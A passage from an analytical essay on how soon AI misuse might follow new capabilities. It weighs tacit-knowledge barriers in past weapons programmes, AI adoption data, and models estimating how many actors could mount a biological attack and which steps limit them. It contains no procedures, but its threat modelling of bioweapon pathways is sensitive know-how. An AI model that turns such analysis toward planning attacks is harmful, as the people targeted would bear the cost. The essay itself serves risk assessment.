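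Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may be unaware of what they are doing right. Some exists only in a team, because no member has all of it, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take their skills to other countries. She agreed with this policy at first, but later concluded that where the knowledge belonged to teams, keeping them together on similar work preserved the expertise that governments wanted to fade.

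It is uncertain how much of the delay came from tacit knowledge. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, describes an American programme with low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. With steady support, its two decades of work could have taken much less time. The Soviet programme was inefficient but eventually produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review of the same book by the physician Amesh Adalja, also notes that she does not claim large-scale production is impossible, only that it is likelier in certain circumstances. The five-year figure is the time a factory took to supply an army, and a small group would have far fewer resources but might also settle for producing much less.

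The former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed tended to begin by telling her that their work was easy. This makes the interviews more persuasive, because experts might be expected to exaggerate the difficulty of what they do. When she asked them to explain how a terrorist group would get through each stage, one Russian scientist kept thinking of further things the group would need to know, and eventually conceded that it was not so simple. People with a skill may therefore underestimate how hard it is for others, including when they advise governments or write tests for AI models.

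### Loyal people in separate rooms

Tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side, often for months, and a secret programme restricts that contact. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that how a programme organises its work can decide whether it succeeds, and that secrecy makes good organisation much harder. Managers divide the work so that no one can reveal too much. A scientist who is stuck may then not know that a colleague nearby has solved the problem, or even that the colleague is part of the programme.

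Secrecy also leads leaders to appoint people they trust not to defect, who are not always the most competent. She told Hear This Idea that loyal staff replaced capable scientists in Iraq, and that a dentist ran one of South Africa's biological weapons facilities. Buying equipment does not make up for missing skill. Iraq and Libya both obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, but inspectors later found them still in their delivery crates because nobody knew how to use them.

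The host worried that if these weapons programmes failed because dictators and cults are bad managers, the next one might have a better manager. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy would push even a competent leader towards choosing loyalty over skill. That is plausible, but only a handful of covert programmes are well known, and most of them had several weaknesses at once, so it is impossible to tell from them how a well-run programme would fare.

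### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the standard example of a group with money and educated members that still failed. *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera's 2026 essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, puts the cult's wealth at about $1 billion and counts doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its specialists. Members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Kameido, Tokyo, but harmed no one. They had made mistakes at several stages, from choosing the material to spraying it. Olvera argues that each step might have looked correct on paper, and that the specialists went wrong because they had no experience with these tasks.

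Accounts differ on how qualified Aum's biological weapons team was. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hear This Idea podcast that its members knew no biology, except for a leader who had trained in the wrong part of the field. If so, the case mainly shows that general scientific education and a large budget are not enough to make such weapons, and it is weak evidence of what a trained microbiologist could do with good instructions.

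The cult did better with chemical weapons, making the nerve agent sarin and killing 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), considers even this a limited result for such a rich group attacking a crowded, enclosed space. He contrasts weapons of mass destruction with weapons of "mass disruption", which spread panic but kill relatively few, though a group with only the latter can still do terrible harm.

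A commenter on Olvera's essay, who reports having worked with DNA, wrote that Aum had been freakishly incompetent and pointed to a biological attack that succeeded. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave more than 700 people in an Oregon town food poisoning. No one died, and the attack took far less skill than a military programme. The long delays in the Soviet and American programmes are therefore a poor guide to how long cruder attacks would take.

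The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, fit the argument about know-how better. At first, many officials feared that terrorists had acquired a sophisticated weapon. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government researcher who had spent his career working with anthrax. If the FBI was right, the necessary skill had not spread to a terrorist group.

### Apprentices, kits and robots

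Biologists whom Olvera interviewed describe ordinary laboratory work in a way that fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. They compare learning it to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery, in which the learner fails many times while someone more experienced watches. Students may need more than fifty attempts to learn even how to move small amounts of liquid correctly. Experienced workers can tell from slight changes in how a sample looks or behaves that something has gone wrong. Someone working alone and in secret in an improvised laboratory would have no teacher to point this out. He would often see only that the experiment had failed, and might take weeks to find out why, if he ever did.

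The same commenter thought this exaggerated, saying that most solutions, in their experience, tolerate imperfect technique and that first-year university courses teach students to spot the measurement errors Olvera describes. Olvera and the commenter may both be right, but about different tasks. A process can consist mostly of routine steps and still depend on one or two that few people can perform. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a researcher from Belgium who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique for virus research. He mastered it but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

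A more serious objection is that manufacturers keep turning skill into products. One British laboratory that had failed to build a TEA laser bought one from a Canadian firm, and no longer needed the knowledge that Collins had found to be so hard to pass on. Biologists now buy kits for tasks that once took long practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that kits and machines remove some problems but create new ones, which users need enough expertise to recognise. She cites a former student's finding that a machine used in almost every biology laboratory automates only one step of its process. Online forums are full of scientists asking how to get their kits to work, and a colleague's solution often fails in another laboratory.

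But scientists buy kits because on balance they save effort. In the introduction to *Roundtable*, Lynn Eden asks whether the argument will survive newer tools such as CRISPR, which made gene editing much easier, and suggests finding out which skills each tool requires and which it makes unnecessary. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a summary of the 2014 book, praises its account of the past but rejects its optimism that the barriers will remain as biotechnology advances. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to estimate how much each tool helps with the whole process, whether half a percent or ten percent, instead of assuming that it changes everything. But several small savings can add up, which analysts could miss if they judge each tool separately.

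She is not certain the barrier will last. When the host suggested that her argument implied a slow spread rather than no spread, she replied that she could not rule out somebody using AI to produce a biological weapon. But she doubted that a machine could ever judge by sight whether cells were healthy, the host's example of a worrying tool. Olvera is more inclined to expect such tools. She reports that AI can already comment on a laboratory worker's technique from live video, and that drug companies run robots into which experts have built many of the small judgements people make by feel. Experts still have to calibrate these systems for each new procedure, so a novice could not simply repurpose one.

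Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected this to change eventually. They thought general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could make expertise far easier to transfer. Commercial laboratories might then do some of the work for customers who lacked the skill. Olvera believes no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, provided there is proper regulation, but she says the rules are not yet in place.

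## The case that AI shortens the wait

AI may need less adaptation and teaching than earlier technologies did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, breeders had to develop a corn hybrid for each district, and anyone who wanted a TEA laser had to learn from someone who had built one. AI runs on devices people already own, takes instructions in plain language, and can explain how to use it. Agents can do some of the adapting, and an improved model reaches all its users at once.

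### Equipment people already own

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did, partly because a chatbot costs much less to try. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that closer parallels are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years rather than decades. The low cost of trying AI may make the comparison with computers unfair, but it also gives reason to expect a shorter wait.

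A chatbot runs in a company's data centre, so the user needs only a phone or laptop, which removes most of the delay in getting access. For work done entirely on a computer, such as programming or writing fraudulent emails, the user also has most of the necessary equipment. People who need a laboratory still have to find one. Easy access also doesn't guarantee use. Penda's clinicians had an AI button in their ordinary software and ignored it in about 40% of visits.

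### A tool that can explain itself

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes AI as the first technology that acts when "prompted simply with our faintest desires". Users don't have to memorise commands, and if an answer is poor they can ask the model how to improve the question. Penda needed respected colleagues to show clinicians how to use its tool, but a chatbot can do some of that coaching itself. This might matter more to a secretive group than to a clinic, because the group can't bring in a trainer or post its problems on a forum.

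This shortens the time a beginner needs to get started, but the user must still judge the answers. The American doctors all knew how to put a question to GPT-4, but they gained only two percentage points from using it. Beginners also don't know which details to ask about. The physicists who stood their capacitors on the bench didn't know that wire length mattered, so they would have needed a model that mentioned it without being asked.

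### Agents that do the adapting

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants join the economy without anyone redesigning it for them, and an AI with human-level skills should be able to do the same. Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who liked its work could start another copy instead of risking a bad hire.

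Agents of this kind would remove much of the delay from local adaptation, which held back hybrid corn and took up much of Penda's effort. Attackers would gain more from this than most users, because no reputable supplier will adapt a product for them. They would still have to wait for anything that depends on physical work or another person's permission.

Patel does not think current models are like this. He recounts a conversation with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel points out that a job involves many such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and even from day to day, and that training a model for each would not be worthwhile. People learn to make them at work, and in December 2025 he saw no reliable way for AI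 to do the same.

Models have improved since then, but the problem remains. The research group Epoch AI recently tried six of them on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### One update for everybody

Factories kept their shafts and belts for years because replacing them was expensive, but an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and users keep the same interface. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much a user can gain from such a change. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. It randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6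 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, and no group worked without AI.

Automatic updates remove the wait for users to replace old equipment, but users may not take advantage of the improvement. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that people can't directly notice how much better one very advanced model is than another, so much of the extra ability is wasted when the model has to work with them.

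Central control also helps defenders against misuse. An AI company can restrict or withdraw a model for all its users on the same day, whereas no seed company could recall corn that farmers had already planted. But an AI company can't do this with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Slow organisations or missing skills?

Patel uses the immigrant comparison to argue against the idea that AI's economic effects are small because technologies take time to spread. "I think this is cope", he writes, meaning an excuse to avoid admitting that the models cannot yet do most jobs. Companies hire new staff all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that employers would be spending trillions on AI if it could do their work. AI companies' revenue was far below that. Patel makes an exception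 for programming, where he accepts that AI was already providing a lot of value.

If Patel is right, the low level of misuse so far is weak evidence of how long misuse will lag behind capability. Firms and attackers may have been waiting for a model good enough to help them, and could move quickly once they have it. But he expects models' ability to learn on the job to improve in steps, and thinks it may take five to ten years to reach a human level.

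Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives organisations more of the blame for the delay but doesn't expect them to hold AI back for long. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists things that would limit even an extremely intelligent system, including slow experiments, missing data, and laws and customs. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, and suggests that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he acknowledges that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but thinks this will only delay its effects. He argues that start-ups will either sell established firms the help they need or take their customers. Amodei's company would profit if he were right, but Detroit Edison did give manufacturers this kind of help.

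Cowen had already discussed the question on Patel's podcast. He is optimistic about the models themselves but expects people and institutions to be the bottleneck. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. He argues that a large part of the economy, including government and much that it subsidises, is slow to adopt anything new, and he gives university faculty meetings as an example. That part's share of the economy tends to grow as other sectors become more efficient. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity, which he says took up to forty years, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth.

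Few of these obstacles would hinder an attacker, but another of Cowen's arguments would still apply. In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines the result, as when a basketball team keeps giving up points because of its worst defender. Economists call this the O-ring model, and Cowen expects humans to soon be the weakest contributors in teams that include AI. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack similarly depended on several steps, so help with the steps its members could already manage would not have made it succeed.

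A study of British firms supports Cowen's emphasis on organisations. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) describes the study, which the two carried out with Diane Coyle and Rebecca Riley using an official survey of management practices. Firms that scored higher for structured management in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023, even after the researchers accounted for size, age, industry, location and productivity. Tracking performance and setting clear targets mattered most. Management scores did not predict the use of robots or specialised software, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI.

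Poquiz and Nguyen caution that these technologies were at different stages of maturity, and the 2023 figures cover only the earliest adopters of modern AI. Well-managed firms may also differ from others in ways the survey missed. Still, the finding suggests that even a tool that works in plain language needs some organisation around it. Secret weapons programmes tended to be badly managed, and a group that hides its work from its own members would struggle to set shared targets or compare results.

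### How many people use AI, and how much

A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their first mass-market model. The economists also found that AI had spread faster than the internet, though at work it had spread only as fast as the personal computer.

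Narayanan and Kapoor object that this compares people who try a free service with people who bought an expensive machine, and that AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the survey leaves out AI that businesses build into their own systems, and that it probably misses the heaviest individual users.

Businesses have followed more slowly. In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, the share grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI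 use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. Health care and social assistance were slightly above average, at 27.6%, although a clinic that uses AI only for paperwork counts as a user.

If every business eventually adopts AI, the logistic formula gives a k of about 0.5 for each of these periods. At that speed, AI would go from a quarter of American businesses to three quarters in a little over four years, about a tenth of the time the washing machine took in American homes. Many of the businesses not yet using AI are small. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), plots October data in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were already using AI.

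Other sources give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a business payment card company, who are unlikely to be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

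Uptake has been fast by any of these measures, though most users still spend little time with the tools. Fast uptake does not necessarily mean that users get more done.

### Programmers who felt faster

Programmers took up AI early, and METR has measured its effect on their work several times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task with even odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

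Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not occur in other settings. These developers already knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Programmers have also long since replaced the early-2025 models. But the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is a reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

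In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
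| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. It believes the true time savings were larger, because the missing developers and tasks were those for which people expected AI to help most.

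Reluctance to give up a tool is good evidence that people use it but weaker evidence that it helps, since the developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them time too. The benefit may also vary between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates that the average time saving was 6% and that the developer AI helped most saved 25%. The 25% figure is partly luck, because it is the highest of several dozen noisy estimates, but for misuse the most successful users matter more than the average.

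METR (2026) also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive chart that would have taken far longer by hand and that the project hardly needed. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could check the public work of two respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain, and it concluded that both were exaggerating.

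### More code, few more releases

A large increase in coding does not necessarily bring an equal increase in finished software. In a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. More new apps appeared in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The researchers attribute this to the later stages of the work, which people still do largely themselves, as Cowen would have predicted. They expect AI to take on more of those stages as it improves.

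The effects are smaller still across whole firms. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok reports a similar Census Bureau finding for jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of American firms saw no effect from AI on how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

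Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, as the Reuters reporter Lucia Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%. Over the full year productivity grew by 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but late 2019 was three years before ChatGPT. Productivity at corporations outside finance rose 5.0% over the past year, while productivity in manufacturing fell slightly.

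None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and they would miss some early gains because of the productivity J-curve. So far, the data show that AI is being adopted quickly but has not produced fast results for the economy as a whole. David found roughly the same pattern for electric motors and computers.

The clearest sign of fast results comes from a company that makes AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmarks and method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of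 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

Like General Electric with its motors, Anthropic makes the technology and employs people who understand it. A few skilled programmers planning an attack would lack that advantage, but they would have no customers to reassure and few colleagues to retrain, so they might see results well before an ordinary business did. The evidence from programming is a much weaker guide to plans that depend on laboratory work, because a programmer can often test a change within seconds, while someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

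## The case that harm does not wait for wide adoption

One person can be enough to carry out an attack, so even the best-known people who argue that AI will spread slowly do not conclude from this that misuse will come late.

### Attackers have nothing to reorganise

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay and asked what would follow if it was wrong. He agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about attacks than they were. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, for the Knight Institute. They pointed out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a tool. A fraudster using a chatbot, for example, doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators.

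Kapoor and Narayanan expect misuse to depend instead on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The 2025 essay, also for the Knight Institute, argues that filters that catch scams protect people better than limits on what a model may write, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for a scam. Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for resilience on examples like these.

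The offence-defence balance affects how much damage attackers do once both sides have the new tools, but it does not determine when the first attack comes. Most defenders are organisations, so slow adoption can work against them. If a hospital takes three years to improve its security and a criminal needs three months to learn a new method, the hospital is exposed for most of those three years. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

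The slow adoption of electric motors is therefore only partial evidence that misuse will come late, since a new attacker has no factory to rebuild. Attackers still have to learn skills and find equipment, but even if that takes most of them ten years, the timing of the first attack depends on the fastest.

### The first of a hundred

Suppose, for illustration, that a model first shows a dangerous capability in year 0, and that the share of people who want to misuse it and can do so follows the logistic formula, with T = 10 years and k = 0.6 a year. Half of those who want to misuse it can then do so by year 10, but about 0.25%, or 1/(1+exp(6)), already can in year 0. Among N such people, the expected number able to misuse it reaches one when the share reaches 1/N, in year T - ln(N-1)/k.

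| Motivated actors | Expected number able in year 0 | When the expected number reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | Year 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.25 | Year 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | Before year 0 |

The typical actor waits ten years in every row, but the first one may wait six years, two years or hardly any time. If each of 100 actors independently has a 1% chance of being able to attack, the expected number who can is one, but the chance that at least one can is 63%.

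The date of the first misuse depends on how many motivated actors there are and where they fall on the adoption curve. Having ten times as many actors brings the date forward by about four years. If secrecy delays them all by five years, the first of 100 actors is ready in year 7.3 instead of year 2.3. If one of them is already a trained specialist, that actor could be ready almost immediately.

The earliest dates also depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody has the data to determine. The logistic curve is always above zero, so it includes some users even before the capability exists. In year 0, it gives an expected 2.5 able actors out of 1,000, while an S-curve based on the normal distribution, with the same midpoint and spread, gives 0.5. The curves differ much less on when the first of 100 actors is ready, which is year 3.0 on the normal curve.

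Dario Amodei has made the same argument, without the formula, that even a very small share of a large enough group includes at least one person. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his worry that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

### How many people could do it

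The reply is that a person still has to learn how to do it and have the motive, the equipment and enough privacy to finish. People with all of these may be so rare that none are among the early adopters. David Manheim, who founded a group that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet according to Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

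Olvera asked two experts how many people in the United States have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, started with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students in the life sciences. He assumed that about three quarters had the basic laboratory skill and that 20 to 30% of those could use the right equipment. He put the result at 20,000 to 30,000 people, though his percentages give 15,000 to 22,500. He thought about a third of them would work out the method without help, leaving 6,000 to 10,000. Including private companies could raise that figure by half or triple it.

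Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, began with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people that included technicians and industry staff. He assumed that one in ten knew how to do a particularly difficult step and one in ten laboratories had the right equipment. He also assumed that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the work would take. These assumptions left 40 to 70 people.

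The experts disagreed mainly about how hard the difficult step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. The second question affects the estimates more. Without the requirement for unsupervised access, Montague's method gives 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's estimate for universities. So two specialists can roughly agree on how many people have the skill and equipment but differ a hundredfold on how many could use them in secret. On the illustrative curve, a hundredfold difference in the number of motivated actors shifts the first misuse by nearly eight years.

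Neither estimate accounts for motive. Olvera argues that people who want to cause harm usually weigh the advantages and drawbacks of different methods, and that for almost any goal a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control than a disease. AI makes planning those attacks easier too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison. Biological weapons might have a low ceiling on adoption, like hybrid corn in western Nebraska, however good the instructions become, though one person with unusual aims might still choose one.

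### A chain is hard for weak actors

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson studied whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one. "Power" means anything that helps, such as skill and money. They assume it follows a power law, so very powerful actors are rare and weak ones common. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) lists the steps as forming the intention, making a plan, obtaining biological data, producing the pathogen, testing it and releasing it.

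A simplified example shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 30% chance, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. The strong actor completes all six steps 53% of the time, while each weak actor succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. If every actor tries once, nearly nine in ten successful attacks come from strong actors. With only three steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 73% and each weak actor's to 2.7%, so weak actors account for almost four in five successes.

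In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, if an attack happens, the attacker is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits people most, so AI that helps only with the easier steps would change little. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same tool.

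Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step by far is finding out whether a newly designed organism will spread. This depends mostly on the people or environment it spreads through, so nobody can calculate it from the design. Each new version needs fresh tests, and each round has to wait for the results of the last. Montague thinks that even very advanced AI could not avoid this, because the necessary data does not exist. He judges, without having measured it, that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones.

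If Montague is right, AI would not remove this delay. He is most concerned about medium-sized groups with an extreme ideology, such as Aum Shinrikyo, because lone actors could not afford the tests and most states have easier ways to fight wars. His argument covers only new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Somebody using a known disease could avoid much of the testing, although he expects defenders to contain a familiar disease more easily. An attack that fell far short of a global catastrophe could still kill many people.

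### The odds for a lone actor

The estimates for American laboratories leave out people who might learn the skills and set up their own laboratories. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy non-profit GovAI, includes them. It covers attacks by one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, that start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000 people. It identifies three main technical barriers: finding a virus that would cause an epidemic, making it, and carrying out the rest of the plan without being stopped.

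Righetti estimates the yearly chance that an attack starts an epidemic by multiplying estimates of how many people have the education and money to try, how many of those could do the laboratory work and overcome the practical obstacles, how many would want to, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could already make a virus as complex as influenza and get past the practical obstacles, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. Righetti assumes very few would try, with 0.3 attempts a year for every million biologists who have a doctorate and laboratory training, and a tenth of that rate for people with a first degree in science or engineering. The resulting chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year.

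Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of these science and engineering graduates make such a virus and helps them plan the attack. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report. Their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it. Over ten years at constant rates, Righetti's central estimates imply about a 1.5% chance of at least one such epidemic without the help and about 10% with it.

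These figures suggest that the risk is low but present from the start, with no initial safe period, and that it rises each year as AI spreads. The logistic-curve example assumes that everybody is motivated, so the lag lasts until one of them becomes able to cause harm. In Righetti's model, tens of thousands of people are already able, and the timing depends on when one of them wants to.

Helpful AI would also change who the likely attacker is. Righetti's rounded central estimates, multiplied together, imply that biologists with doctorates account for about two thirds of the attempts by capable people today. In the AI scenario, their own chances improve, but their share falls to about a sixth because the other groups are so much larger. Sandberg and Nelson predict this shift when steps disappear from the chain.

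All of these numbers are very uncertain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Motive is even harder to estimate, since governments may not disclose plots they have stopped. In Transformer, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more.

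Righetti's estimates of perseverance suggest that a long learning period prevents some attacks as well as delaying others. Of the people who put a month into such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. A firm that finds a new technology difficult can keep paying staff to learn it, but most lone attackers would give up or choose another weapon. Without AI, the graduates who succeed would mostly be those willing to work for at least a year. To help many more graduates succeed, AI would have to shorten the learning period to between three and six months, which Righetti considers a high bar.

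### Lone actors, small groups and states

A lone actor avoids most organisational delays. For work done entirely on a computer, the main delay left is learning to judge the model's answers, so harm could follow a new capability within weeks or months. Laboratory work still takes practice, equipment and privacy. A novice might need years, if they ever succeeded, while a specialist with a laboratory might need no help from AI at all. The danger of an early attack comes mainly from people between these two, who have most of what they need but lack something a model can supply.

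A group can recruit specialists and divide the work, which helps if no single member has all the skills. It can also spend more. Righetti cites estimates that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, compared with $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. But groups face some of the same delays as ordinary organisations, because members have to train one another and coordinate. A larger group also has more people who could give the plan away. In research that Righetti cites, lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, while groups were arrested after 370. It is unclear how much of that time they spent on anything illegal, but a group that needed two years to learn a technique would often be arrested before it finished.

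States have the fewest problems with money, equipment and trained staff, and their own police are not a threat to them. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect rival states to match the most capable AI models within months. Yet organisational delays affect states most, as the five years at Stepnogorsk show, and secrecy makes those delays worse. AI may also add less to a programme that already employs experts. For biological weapons, at least, the timing of state misuse probably depends more on whether a government wants the weapon than on when a model becomes good enough to help.

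## Whether AI can pass on laboratory skill

Righetti's estimate of the risk rises mainly because it assumes that AI could enable more science graduates to make a virus. Specialists disagree about whether a model can teach that kind of work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the models of 2024 could already guide a motivated person through it. They think safety assessments wrongly assume that a weapon-maker needs tacit knowledge.

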